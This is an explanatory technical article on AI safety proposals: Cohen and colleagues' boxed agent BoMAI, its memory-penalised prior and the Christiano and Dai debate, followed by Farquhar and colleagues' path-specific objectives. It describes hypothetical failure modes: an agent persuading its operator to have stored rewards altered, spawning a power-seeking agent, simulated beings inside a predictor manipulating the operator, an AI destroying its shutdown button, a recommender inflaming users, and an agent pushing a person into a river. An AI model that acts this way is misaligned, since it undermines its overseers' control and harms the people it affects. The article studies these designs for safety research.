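Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence because it holds for any task the operator rewards. They expect, but don't prove, that BoMAI will do far better than the mentor, since no person learns everything their observations could teach them. For example, an operator who supplied enough data on cancer might get useful research proposals even if the mentor knew little about the disease.

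### What it costs to include the truth

All four theorems assume that the true environment is in $\mathcal{M}$ and the mentor's true policy is in $\mathcal{P}$. If either is missing from its class, it gets no weight, however much data BoMAI sees. The true environment contains the operator, whose replies depend on their life outside the room, so $\mathcal{M}$ has to include a model of the entire world. One way to satisfy the assumption is to let both classes contain every computable function, but BoMAI must then simulate the world alongside a vast number of alternatives, which Cohen and colleagues call "wildly intractable".

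Planning also takes a lot of computation. With only two possible actions at each step, a 40-step episode has about a trillion possible sequences of actions, and BoMAI has far more than two to choose from because its actions are passages of text. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Paul Christiano doubted that searching every sequence would be smarter than a group with one person for each sequence, since the group could carry out the same search by hand and would probably think of something better. Cohen replied that a practical version would search only the more promising sequences, though researchers would then have to check that the approximation didn't introduce new dangers.

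Christiano also asked why anyone with such a good model of physics would build BoMAI. They could simulate a person and give the simulation a long time to think, which seemed to him both safer and more useful. Cohen answered that BoMAI would surpass people long before its models were good enough to simulate anyone exactly. But the theorems describe the limit, where the models are exact. Christiano thought an argument for safety in the limit should come with an argument for usefulness in the limit, because otherwise a design might become safe only by becoming too slow to compete.

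### Two models that fit the same data

On-policy accuracy covers the actions BoMAI takes, and the second theorem extends this to the actions the mentor would take. But BoMAI chooses a plan by comparing all possible policies, including many that nobody has tried. Its model could be badly wrong about these without ever having made a bad prediction.

If the model underrates an untried plan, BoMAI has no reason to try it, and the error can last forever unless the mentor would try the plan. The error reduces BoMAI's reward but does no other harm. If the model overrates an untried plan, BoMAI carries it out.

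Cohen and colleagues describe a pair of models that shows how dangerous this could be. Both simulate the whole world correctly. They differ in what they count as the reward:

- In $\nu^*$, the reward is the number the operator enters. The model simulates the world until the operator types, then outputs that number.
- In $\nu^\dagger$, the reward is the number held in a particular cell of the computer's memory. The model simulates the world until a year after the step in question, then outputs whatever the cell contains.

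If nobody alters the cell, it still contains what the operator typed, so the two models make identical predictions. Every update then multiplies their weights by the same factor, and the ratio between the weights stays the same no matter how many episodes the agent completes.

$\nu^*$ and $\nu^\dagger$ lead to different plans. Suppose a ten-step episode of honest work earns 7. BoMAI could instead spend the episode persuading the operator to have a technician change the stored rewards to 1 after the door opens. The operator is annoyed by this and enters only 0.2 per step. Under $\nu^*$ the persuasion plan earns 2, so BoMAI does the honest work. Under $\nu^\dagger$, if the plan has an 80% chance of success within the year, its expected reward is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. BoMAI then has a reason to influence the outside world, and a more capable agent might prefer to create another agent that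 could seize enough power to guarantee the change.

The operator finishes entering the rewards before the door opens, but someone can still change them afterwards because they are stored as numbers in a computer. This is true even if the room is perfectly sealed throughout.

BoMAI might also plan with $\nu^\dagger$ for thousands of episodes and do nothing unusual, because it found no workable way to alter the cell. Its good behaviour would then not be evidence that it was using the right model.

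Cohen and colleagues argue informally that experience will make BoMAI safe early on, because it will soon notice that it earns nothing more in an episode once the door opens. The mentor can demonstrate this as often as necessary. They expect BoMAI to learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. But demonstrations with the door can't distinguish the two models, because under $\nu^\dagger$ the cells for the remaining steps also contain zeros unless somebody changes them. The prior therefore has to favour $\nu^*$, and Cohen and colleagues build one that penalises models for the memory they use during an episode.

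### Whether trial and error is enough

Christiano questioned whether the theorem about BoMAI's safety needed any device like the two in the 2019 design, a penalty on slow models and a drug that sometimes made the operator forget the episode before leaving. He argued in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that a limit already allows for any finite number of mistakes. The agent's chosen model loses weight whenever its prediction differs from the intended model's and the intended model is right. This can happen only finitely many times, so it stops after some episode.

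Cohen objected that $\nu^\dagger$ might never lose weight, because the two models make the same predictions whenever the agent leaves the memory alone. Christiano accepted this but said it didn't matter, because the agent isn't tampering as long as the models make the same predictions about what it is doing. To act on the incentive, the agent must choose a plan for which their predictions differ, and the outcome will be evidence against $\nu^\dagger$.

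In the example with the technician, suppose $\nu^\dagger$ begins with a weight of 0.4 and $\nu^*$ with 0.3. BoMAI tries the scheme, but the technician refuses to help and the operator enters 0.2 at every step, for a total of 2. That total had a probability of 0.2 under $\nu^\dagger$ and was almost certain under $\nu^*$. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.08 for $\nu^\dagger$ and about 0.3 for $\nu^*$. Since $\nu^*$ now has much more weight, BoMAI goes back to honest work.

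The correction comes after the operator has left the room to carry out the scheme, and only if the scheme fails. If the technician changed the cell before BoMAI next read its history, the recorded total would be 10, and the evidence would favour $\nu^\dagger$. Christiano noted that the theorems exclude this case by assuming that the computer's memory stays intact, and that safety in the limit is fairly easy to prove if nothing can go irreversibly wrong along the way.

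Cohen conceded the logical point but said the aim had been a design that becomes safe without having to behave dangerously first. Under Christiano's argument, BoMAI learns not to tamper by trying it, whereas Cohen wanted its predictions about tampering to become correct without any test.

One way to protect the early period would be to let the mentor handle the first $E$ episodes. If $E$ were large enough, the penalty on slow models would have ruled out models like $\nu^\dagger$ before BoMAI made its first choice. But BoMAI would have little experience of its own policy, so its predictions about that policy might be inaccurate for a while. Cohen thought that during this time the agent could be dangerous only by being confused, as a self-driving car can be. Cohen couldn't think of a plausible model that would cause a disaster, but didn't put much weight on this because it had taken months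 to notice $\nu^\dagger$.

Christiano remained unconvinced that the design met Cohen's stronger aim. He argued that a memory cell is only one of many things that could match the operator's reward in all past data and differ from it later, and that the proof might still rely on trial and error to deal with the others. Cohen replied that every step of the proof works by making predictions about untried actions accurate, so it should treat other dangerous models in the same way. Wei Dai asked for a concrete bound on how many episodes BoMAI would need before it became safe, which Cohen did not have. Dai also noted that a bound might be of only academic interest if a single bad episode could be disastrous.

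## A world model that treats the outside as frozen

BoMAI can't tell from experience whether its reward is the number the operator types or, as in the memory-cell model, the number stored in the computer a year later. Cohen and colleagues therefore based the prior on how much memory a model needs. The memory-cell model needs more because it has to keep track of what people do after the door opens, as well as the sealed room, which is all a model needs to track to predict what the operator will type.

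### A machine with two phases

Each world model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that mathematicians use to study what computers can and can't calculate. The machine has one or more tapes divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and is always in one of a finite number of states. Given the current state and the symbols under the tape heads, a finite table of rules determines what the machine writes, which heads move and which state comes next.

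BoMAI's machines have five tapes:

- an action tape, which lists BoMAI's actions in order
- a noise tape, which supplies random bits
- an output tape, on which the machine writes observations and rewards in binary code
- a short work tape with $\ell$ cells
- a long work tape with no limit

The machine reads an action, does a calculation, and writes bits on the output tape that represent the observation and reward at that step. It then moves on to the next action. The same actions can produce different outputs if the noise differs, and the model's probability for an observation and reward is the probability of the corresponding output.

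During an episode, the head on the long tape can't move, so the machine has to compute on the $\ell$ cells of the short one. After the last step it enters a second phase, in which it can use both work tapes but can't write output. This phase ends when the machine moves on to the next action.

Suppose episode 12 takes an hour on Friday, and the operator reads about the problem over the weekend before returning for episode 13 on Monday. An accurate model can handle this as follows:

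1. During the episode, simulate the room on the short tape and output what the operator types.
2. After the episode, work out on the long tape what happened elsewhere in the world during that hour.
3. Let the simulated operator out of the room and simulate the weekend.
4. Copy Monday's room, with the operator back inside, onto the short tape.

The model treats the outside world as frozen when it calculates Friday's rewards, and calculates Friday's changes to the outside world afterwards. This loses no accuracy, because nothing passes between the room and the rest of the world while the door is closed. An agent that plans with this model has no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the outside world.

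The memory-cell model can't postpone its calculation in this way. Friday's rewards depend on what a technician does later, and the machine has to output them before the episode phase ends, so it must simulate the technician on the short tape. It could use the second phase to work out in advance where every possible conversation would lead. But unless the table of results fit into $\ell$ cells, it would be on the long tape, which the machine can't access during the episode.

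BoMAI considers every machine of this kind, with every value of $\ell$. One of them is a true model as long as the world follows computable laws, whether or not they involve chance. A finite short tape is enough for the room because the room's contents have only finitely many possible configurations.

### What an extra cell costs

The prior weight of a model $\nu$ is

$$w(\nu) \propto g(\nu)\,\beta^{\ell},$$

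where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose, and $g(\nu)$ depends only on the machine's rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right model needs 100 cells and the memory-cell model needs 106, and that $g$ is the same for both. If $\beta$ is 0.5, each extra cell halves the weight, so the odds against the memory-cell model are $2^6$, or 64 to 1. If $\beta$ is 0.1, they are a million to 1.

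The penalty applies to harmless models too. If a crude model of the operator needs 100 cells and an accurate one needs 106, the accurate one also starts with odds of a million to 1 against it at $\beta$ = 0.1. One bit of evidence doubles its weight relative to the crude model, so it needs about 20 bits to catch up. If each episode provides a tenth of a bit, that takes 200 episodes, compared with 60 at $\beta$ = 0.5. The accurate model eventually catches up because the penalty applies only once, while evidence keeps accumulating. This is why the theorems about BoMAI's predictions and rewards hold for any $\beta$ above 0.

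If instead the memory-cell model needs six fewer cells, the penalty favours it. At $\beta$ = 0.1 the odds are then a million to 1 against the right model, and a lower $\beta$ makes them worse. The design's safety therefore depends on which model is smaller.

Tape isn't the only place where a machine can store information. It can also store some in its current state, since a machine with 1,024 possible states can use them to remember ten bits. If the prior penalised only tape, a machine with an enormous number of states could keep track of the outside world without paying for it. In their 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues therefore define a model's space as $\ell + \log_2 S$, where $S$ is its number of states, and use the prior

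$$w(\nu) \propto \frac{1}{S^2 N_S}\,\beta^{\,\ell + \log_2 S}.$$

$N_S$ is the number of different machines with $S$ states. Dividing by $N_S$ splits the weight equally among those machines. The paper proves that this prior has finite entropy, which the theorems about the mentor require.

### Which models count as benign

To prove anything about safety, Cohen and colleagues need a precise way to say that a model's reward doesn't depend on the outside world. They can't simply ask whether outside events cause the reward in the model, because its output is a string of bits, and the model may contain nothing that a person would recognise as an event. They connect the model to reality with four definitions:

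- A *real-world feature* is a function from the state of the real world to a number between 0 and 1. It need not have a value at every moment. One example is the reward the operator has typed since BoMAI's last action.
- A feature is *properly timed* if it has a value at least once between any two consecutive actions, whatever the actions are.
- A world model *models* a properly timed feature $F$ if, for every possible sequence of actions and at every step, the probabilities it gives to the possible rewards equal the real probabilities of the first value $F$ takes after that step's action.
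- A world model is *benign* if it models some feature whose values in episode $i$ are not causal descendants of anything in the outside world that is itself a descendant of the actions of episode $i$.

The third definition covers every sequence of actions, including those BoMAI never tries. If a model meets it, a plan that maximises reward in the model also maximises $F$ in reality. An agent that plans with a benign model therefore gains nothing through its effects on the outside world, though it can still gain by influencing the operator.

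The model that predicts what the operator types is benign because the operator is in the room. The memory-cell model, as described, isn't benign. It even fails the timing condition, since the cell's contents a year from now don't yet exist when BoMAI takes its next action.

### From small models to benign ones

The safety proof depends on the Space Requirements Assumption. Call a model $\varepsilon$-accurate on-policy after episode $i$ if, given the history so far and the policy BoMAI actually follows, the probability it assigns to any future event, however distant, is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. The assumption is that, for small enough $\varepsilon$ and with probability 1, every model that is $\varepsilon$-accurate on-policy but not benign uses more space than a perfectly accurate model $\mu$. The intuition is that an accurate model has to simulate the room anyway, and simulating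 events outside as well takes extra memory.

A lemma shows that the penalty eventually excludes large models. If $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ is the model BoMAI uses in episode $i$, then

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}\ \inf_{\pi}\ P_\mu^{\pi}\left[\exists i_0\ \forall i>i_0:\ \mathrm{Space}(\hat\nu^{(i)}) \le \mathrm{Space}(\mu)\right] = 1.$$

By setting $\beta$ low enough, the designers can make it as probable as they like that BoMAI uses only models no larger than $\mu$ from some episode on, whatever policy it follows. The proof treats all the larger models as one pooled model that makes their average prediction. BoMAI can pick a model from the pool only when the pool as a whole weighs at least as much as $\mu$. If $\beta$ is so low that $\mu$ starts with more than 100 times the pool's weight, the evidence must favour the pool by a factor of at least 100 before BoMAI can pick a model from it. By a result of Hutter's,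 the probability that this happens infinitely often is at most 1 in 100. A lower $\beta$ raises the factor and lowers the probability.

Let $G$ be the event that BoMAI uses only benign models after some episode $i_0$. The theorem, which Cohen and colleagues call Eventual Benignity, is

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}\ P_\mu^{\pi^B}(G) = 1,$$

and its proof is short:

1. With probability 1, there is an episode after which BoMAI's chosen model is always $\varepsilon$-accurate on-policy. This also follows from Hutter's work.
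2. By the lemma, there is probably an episode after which the chosen model is never larger than $\mu$.
3. Take any episode after both of these. If the chosen model were not benign, the assumption would make it larger than $\mu$, which contradicts step 2. The model is therefore benign.

The theorem gives no value for $i_0$, so designers can't use it to tell whether a particular BoMAI has passed that point. It also concerns only the limit as $\beta$ goes to 0. For any one value of $\beta$, the probability may be well below 1, and the proof could require an extremely low value. Suppose the rules of the true model take 1,000 bits to write down, so it has only $2^{-1000}$ of the weight at its tape length. Models with longer tapes together have about $\beta$ times the total weight at that length. To give the true model 100 times as much weight as all of them combined, $\beta$ would have to be about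 $2^{-1007}$. An accurate model would then need about 1,007 bits of evidence to make up for each extra cell, compared with 3.3 at $\beta$ = 0.1. A milder penalty might work in practice, but the proof wouldn't cover it.

Wei Dai raised a practical version of this problem in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, when the prior still penalised computing time, asking whether any value of $\beta$ would make BoMAI both safe and clever enough to be useful. Cohen suggested starting with a very low value, where BoMAI would use a useless but harmless model that predicts random text, and then raising it. Dai replied that designers would still need to know where the unsafe range begins, since they couldn't safely find it by trial and error.

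### Is the right model really smaller?

The intuition behind the Space Requirements Assumption is about models that simulate the outside world. But the 2021 paper acknowledges that a model also counts as non-benign if its reward matches no real-world feature. The assumption has to exclude these models too, and it isn't obvious why they should all be large.

The number of such models depends on what counts as a feature. The definition allows any function of the state of the world, however contrived. If physics were deterministic, what the memory cell will hold in a year would be a function of today's state, so it would have a value before the door opens and before the episode's actions have affected anything outside. Read literally, the definition would then count a version of the memory-cell model as benign. One of the assumptions in the 2019 design dealt only with features that a short English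 sentence could describe. Restoring a limit of that kind might keep the memory-cell model from counting as benign, but more models would then match no feature, and the assumption would have to exclude them as well.

The assumption can also fail because $\mu$ must be accurate for every text BoMAI could print, while a rival model need only be accurate for the texts BoMAI does print. Suppose BoMAI only discusses chemistry. A rival model can leave out everything the operator knows about music and so use, say, 100 fewer cells than $\mu$. If it uses 60 of those cells to simulate events outside, it is still 40 cells smaller than $\mu$, and the assumption is false. BoMAI might still be safe, because a model that left out the music and did not simulate outside events would be smaller than both. But the proof would then have to compare the dangerous models with the smallest accurate model instead of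 with $\mu$.

Simulating the outside world might also help a model predict the operator. If the operator is wondering what will happen that evening, a model needs some account of the evening to predict what the operator types. David Krueger, who won one of Cohen's prizes for a comment on this, suggested that an approximate model might do better to simulate the world itself than the operator's idea of it. Krueger was discussing computing time, but the same could be true of memory. Cohen answered that the operator would not imagine everything a model needs to work out about later episodes, so simulating the operator's thoughts couldn't replace all of that work. A difference of one memory cell would be enough for the theorem, given a low enough $\beta$, but any difference becomes less certain the more the two simulations have in common.

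Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in the OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks with a public leaderboard. For each task, in September 2019, they looked at the agents that used neural networks and scored above the median, and picked the one whose widest hidden layer was smallest. They used the width of that layer as a measure of memory and compared it with the number of variables that describe the state of the task. They left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels, and some other tasks had no agent that qualified, which left ten tasks.

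| State variables | Network width | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | MountainCarContinuous |
| 3 | 8 | Pendulum |
| 4 | 24 | Cartpole |
| 6 | 64 | Acrobot |
| 8 | 64 and 128 | LunarLander (two versions) |
| 11 | 64 and 110 | Walker2d and Ant |
| 24 | 400 and 1,600 | BipedalWalker (two versions) |

Width tends to rise with the number of variables, but this only weakly supports the assumption. The two versions of BipedalWalker have the same number of variables, yet one network is four times as wide as the other, so width depends on more than the size of the environment. Also, the networks choose actions, and they may need much less memory to act well than to predict everything that will happen. The programmers had no particular reason to look for the smallest width that would work.

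The comparison is also between unrelated tasks, whereas the assumption is about a room and the same room plus the outside world. Cohen and colleagues write that the next step would be to compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they had found no such data. They present their results only as a sign that researchers can test the assumption.

### The version that penalised time

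BoMAI's original prior, which Cohen put up for comment in early 2019, was one of a family of priors, starting with Jürgen Schmidhuber's "speed prior", that give less weight to slow programs. To make the memory-cell model slower than the right one, the design relied on the drug that sometimes made the operator forget the episode. Whether the operator forgot was random, and the memory-cell model had to simulate events after the episode before it had read the result, so it would spend some of its time on a future that didn't happen. The safety proof assumed that this work was useless for predicting what did happen.

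Christiano found a way around the time penalty. The prior penalised the time a machine took to run, but not the time needed to work out the machine's rules. A short description could therefore specify a machine whose rules already contained a huge table of predictions for the first $N$ episodes. This description would be only slightly longer than one of the laws of physics alone, but the machine would hardly have to calculate anything.

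Christiano estimated that an honest simulation needed at least $10^{15}$ steps, which would reduce its weight by a factor of at least $e^{10^{12}}$. The table would keep its advantage until the number of episodes was too large for any computer to calculate, and until then the time penalty would have no useful effect. Cohen conceded the point, and the May 2019 revision based a model's weight on its machine's number of states instead of the length of its description.

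The paper appeared at AAAI, an AI conference, in February 2020. Cohen added a note to *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* saying that the prior was now "totally different, and much better". The new prior penalised memory, so the design no longer needed the drug. The new assumption about space replaced two older ones, one about useless computation and the other about which descriptions of a model are natural. The 2021 journal version added the count of states, which matters for tables like Christiano's because a machine with a large table built into its rules needs many states.

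### Intelligent beings inside a predictor

Cohen's largest prize, $120, went to Dai for objecting that a good predictor might contain intelligent beings. A short program can describe a universe much simpler than ours, such as Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. Intelligent beings might evolve in such a universe and work out that somebody is using part of it as a source of predictions. They could predict BoMAI's operator accurately for many episodes, making their universe BoMAI's most probable model. Then they could change their predictions to make BoMAI print something that manipulates the operator and gives them influence over our world.

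Cohen first replied that the beings must use some method to make their predictions. A model that contains only the method is faster than one that also simulates the beings who use it, so the time penalty should favour it. Dai answered that the method might need a very long program, while the program for a universe whose inhabitants would invent it could be short. Dai also pointed out that simulating quantum physics on an ordinary computer seems to take exponential time. A time penalty low enough for an accurate simulation of our world to win would also be too low to rule out the model that simulates the beings, so program length would determine which model wins.

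Christiano restated the argument in terms of bits. To use invented figures, suppose the laws of physics take 1,000 bits to specify and a fast approximation of them takes a million. A model that contains the approximation must include all million bits. The beings need only the 1,000 bits for the laws, plus the bits that specify their own universe, because they can work out the approximation themselves.

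Cohen replied that a program could search for good approximations without containing any beings, and that it should be shorter than a program that does the same search and then betrays its user. Christiano doubted that such a program existed, because a search powerful enough to do the job would probably be a reasoner with its own goals or give rise to one, and asked for a concrete alternative. Cohen didn't have a full algorithm, but noted that many of the powerful algorithms people have discovered are short. Cohen estimated a chance of about one in five that beings or programs with their own goals would dominate the original prior at some point, and considered that very high. Christiano suggested that a much steeper penalty on computation might rule them out, but called this an open question.

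The objection still applies when the penalty is on memory instead of time. The penalty doesn't count memory used between episodes, so a simulated civilisation could live on the long tape and leave only a compact predictor on the short one before each episode begins. If the civilisation were clever enough, its predictor might take fewer cells than a plain simulation of the room, and the penalty would then favour it. If the beings later made false predictions, BoMAI would eventually stop using their model, but perhaps only after the damage was done.

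Another commenter described a model that influences BoMAI without any observed reward ever contradicting its predictions. The model accurately predicts the reward for every text the mentor might print and for the text it predicts will earn the most, but its predictions for all other texts can be false. Suppose the mentor's best text would earn 7. BoMAI could also print text A, which would earn 8, or text B, which would earn 7.5 and lead the operator to do something outside that suits the beings in the model. The model predicts 7.5 for B and 0 for A, so BoMAI prints B, gets the predicted 7.5, and never learns that A would have earned more.

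Cohen argued that the assumptions of the time covered this case. If the model chose which texts to suppress based on their effects on the outside world, its reward would depend on the outside world, and the assumption about useless computation would rule out the model. If it chose them some other way, it would be benign. The commenter wasn't convinced, because the false zeros don't depend on any outside event that the episode's actions cause. The danger comes from the goals of whatever is inside the model, and BoMAI itself has no incentive to affect the outside world.

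The definition of "benign" in the later papers has the same gap. The beings could decide between episodes which texts to suppress and leave a short rule on the short tape. The model's reward would then match a feature inside the room, namely the number the operator types, or 0 if the rule forbids the text. Such a model counts as benign, so Eventual Benignity doesn't exclude it. The space penalty still applies, but only to the few cells the rule takes up.

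The commenter cousin_it asked how BoMAI would avoid running simulations that contain a lot of suffering. Cohen replied that it wouldn't, and that somebody would have to add a feature to prevent them. The question applies to the intended model as well as the dangerous ones, since a perfectly accurate model simulates everyone in the outside world between episodes.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter later argued that advanced AI systems that learn to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. They rebut six arguments against this, most of which involve a subroutine inside the learner. Even if they are right, BoMAI may still be at risk, because besides imitating its mentor, it searches its world model for the text with the highest predicted reward.

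## Changing the objective so that a route does not count

BoMAI gains nothing from the outside world because a sealed room contains its influence until the reward is final. Many systems can't be sealed off this way. A program that recommends news articles has to reach its readers, and what it shows them may change what they want to read next. Farquhar and colleagues leave such a program connected to the world and change what it maximises. Under their path-specific objective (PSO), an action earns credit only for the reward it brings along certain causal paths. The articles still have their full effect on readers, but only part of that effect counts toward the program's objective.

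### Delicate parts of the world

The method is for delicate state, meaning a part of the environment that is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate influence on it can easily do harm). A reader's political beliefs are an example, because no designer could list the right beliefs and reward a program for producing them, and a program that deliberately changed people's beliefs could do a lot of damage.

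Farquhar and colleagues list five reasons why state may be subtle. There may be no ethical ranking of its values, or people may not trust the designers to describe one. The designers may be unable to enforce a reward. For example, if the state is the reward program itself, an agent could rewrite the program so that it no longer punishes rewriting. The law may forbid the reward, such as one for moving a market price. Or the designers may want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without weighing the political consequences.

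Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the state is also stable, which means that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. A puzzle box is manipulable, because the right pressure in the right places opens it, but it is also stable, because someone could use it as a mallet without opening it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already hear persuasion from many sides. They can't prove this, because a state may still be unstable however many examples of ordinary behaviour leave it unharmed, and a single harmful example would show that it is.

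Leaving beliefs out of the reward isn't enough if they still affect the clicks that earn it. To represent this, Farquhar and colleagues split the state at each step $t$ into a robust part, $S_t$, and a delicate part, $Z_t$. In their diagram, the action $A_t$ and both parts of the present state influence both parts of the next state, and both parts influence the reward. The agent can therefore use the delicate state in several ways:

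- directly, through $A_0 \to Z_1 \to R_1$
- by way of its later effects on the robust state, through $A_0 \to Z_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$
- by changing the robust state first, through $A_0 \to S_1 \to Z_2 \to R_2$

The path test finds a possible instrumental control incentive (ICI) on $Z$ in each case.

### An effect along chosen paths

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) worked out how to measure only part of a cause's effect. Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it caused no headaches. The right test is to give each patient the drug and the amount of aspirin that patient would have taken without the drug. Giving every patient the same dose of aspirin wouldn't answer the question, because people also take aspirin for other reasons.

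The two comparisons can disagree. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works for them only with aspirin. The drug works if the experimenter fixes the aspirin dose above zero, but not if the patient takes the amount they would take without the drug, which is none.

Pearl's general definition applies to any set of paths. Let $x$ be the cause's new value and $x^*$ the reference value it is compared with.

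1. Mark the arrows that belong to the chosen paths.
2. Using one set of random inputs, work out the value every variable would take under $x^*$.
3. In each structural function, replace every parent whose arrow is unmarked with its value from step 2.
4. Run this modified model with the same random inputs, once with $x$ and once with $x^*$. The path-specific effect is the difference in the outcome.

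### Deriving the objective

In a PSO, the cause is the agent's action $a$, the reference value is a default action $\bar a$, and the outcome is the total utility $\mathcal{U}$. From the current step onwards, the designers do not mark the arrows to the delicate state from actions or from the robust state. They also assume a policy $\pi$ for the agent's later actions, so that the problem has one decision and the path test applies.

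Proposition 1 of Farquhar and colleagues states that this objective admits no ICI on the delicate state and that, apart from a constant, it equals

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}.$$

This is the return the agent would get if it took action $a$ while the delicate state developed as it would have under $\bar a$. The proof follows from Pearl's definition:

1. Without the unmarked arrows, no directed path leads from the action to any later $Z$. By Theorem 18, the diagram admits no ICI on $Z$.
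2. Each later $Z$ now depends only on the previous $Z$, on random inputs, and on values computed under $\bar a$. It therefore takes its value under $\bar a$, whatever the agent does.
3. Every other variable responds to $a$ as usual, but with these values of $Z$ in its structural function.
4. The path-specific effect is the resulting utility minus the utility under $\bar a$. The amount subtracted is the same for every $a$, so it doesn't affect which action is best.

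The agent's incentives depend on the model in which its choices are optimal. That model lacks the unmarked arrows, although the causal links they represent still exist in the real world.

In the invented recommender from the earlier discussion of ICIs, inflaming posts win extra clicks by inflaming the user. If calm posts are the default, the PSO scores both options as if the user were calm, so calm posts score 5 and inflaming posts score 3. The program therefore shows calm posts, even though inflaming posts would actually get 7 clicks. The score of 3 is the same nested counterfactual that showed the program's ICI on opinion, but the PSO uses it to choose posts.

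### What would have happened otherwise

Designers need some estimate of how the delicate state would develop under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three.

| Method | Value used for the delicate state | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What would follow if a trusted policy chose the actions | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | What a rule predicts from the present state | Knowledge of how the delicate state usually changes |
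| Fixed state | A recorded value, such as the present one | A delicate state that changes little |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and regard the other two as heuristics. The choice of policy matters because if the default policy pestered users, the program would plan for users it had already pestered.

The estimate must not depend on the action being scored, even indirectly. If the designers estimated users' opinions with a survey taken after the posts appeared, the answers would depend on the posts, which would restore the path from posts through opinion to the score. If the designers used the delicate state's real development under the agent's own actions, the agent would be doing ordinary reward maximisation again.

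The estimate also shouldn't depend on the agent's current policy, because the usual guarantees that learning converges would then no longer apply. An earlier proposal, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016), has this dependence. It formalises an idea of the researcher Chris Olah for single-step decisions. The agent scores each action as though the channel it should ignore behaved as it does under the agent's own policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy would score better under that assumption.

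Taylor's example is an AI with a shutdown button and four options. The designers want paperclips if nobody presses the button, and want the AI to shut down if somebody does.

| Action | Is the button pressed? | Score if pressed | Score if not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 0 | 9 |

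No single action is optimal. If the AI makes 10 paperclips, people press the button, and with the button pressed it would have scored better by shutting down. If it shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and it would have scored better by making paperclips. The only solution is to choose between the two at random with equal probability. The AI then expects a score of 5, because it treats the button as independent of its choice. It actually scores 0 either way, because it shuts down when nobody presses the button and makes paperclips when somebody does. Choosing a default in advance avoids this circularity.

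### Why experiments may not give the answer

For a single step, designers can estimate the PSO from two sets of trials. In one, they take the default action and record how often each value $z$ of the delicate state occurs. In the other, they take action $a$ while setting the delicate state to each of those values. If the model's random inputs are independent, Pearl's results give

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{U}_{Z_{\bar a},a}\right] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{U} \mid do(a), do(z)\right] P(z \mid do(\bar a)).$$

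This generally fails for longer tasks because of the path $A_0 \to S_1 \to Z_2$. The robust state $S_1$ must take its value under $a$ where it affects the reward directly, and its value under $\bar a$ where it affects $Z_2$. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a recanting witness, because it tells one story along one path and a different story along another. They prove that experiments cannot determine the effect if such a variable exists. For models with independent random inputs, they also prove that experiments can determine it if there is none. (Farquhar and colleagues restate this criterion with a stray "no" that reverses its meaning, though they apply it correctly.)

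The proof uses two models that agree on every possible experiment but differ on the path-specific effect. The same pair can be described with a recommender that shows a user post A or post B, which the user may share. Anyone who shares a post is interested in its topic the next day. The program then sends a follow-up to users who shared and something different to the rest. It gets a click if what it sends suits the user's interest. Sharing is robust state, interest is delicate state, and post A is the default. There are three equally common kinds of user, which nobody can tell apart in advance.

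| Kind of user | Model 1: shares A? | Model 1: shares B? | Model 2: shares A? | Model 2: shares B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | No | No | No |

In both models, two thirds of users share A and one third share B. No experiment can show which model is right, because nobody can observe how the same user, on the same day, would respond to each post alone. To score post B, the PSO combines what the user does after seeing B with the interest the user would have had after seeing A. In model 1 these never match, so B scores 0. In model 2 they match for two thirds of users, so B scores 0.67. Post A scores 1 in both. If B also earned half a click immediately, the program should show A in model 1 and B in model 2.

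Statisticians still face this problem. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) says that such effects generally cannot be estimated without stronger assumptions. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) gives assumptions under which the effect along one particular path can be identified. One of them is that certain variables are independent across different counterfactual worlds.

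In a simulation, designers can run both actions with the same random inputs and get the answer directly. But a simulator that matches every experiment could still follow model 1 when the world follows model 2. The agent would then choose the wrong post, though it still wouldn't have an ICI on users' interests. Any estimate that doesn't depend on the action removes the incentive, so a bad one makes the agent's choices worse without giving the agent a reason to manipulate anyone.

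### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way always works and gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and it doesn't work while they are there. The delicate state is the person's position, which the agent can change by pushing them into the river. This gives a reward of 0 and clears the path.

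An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. With a fixed-state PSO, the agent scores its plans as if the person will stay on the path. Barging then appears to achieve nothing, so the agent takes the long way. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the fixed value is "in the river", and the agent takes the short way.

To see how accidents affect the result, Farquhar and colleagues also tested a PSO agent that took a random action 10% of the time. They compared the agents' rewards with an "oracle" score, hidden from all the agents, that subtracts 11 for barging.

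| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| PSO | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| PSO with random actions | Usually takes the long way, but uses the short way after an accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

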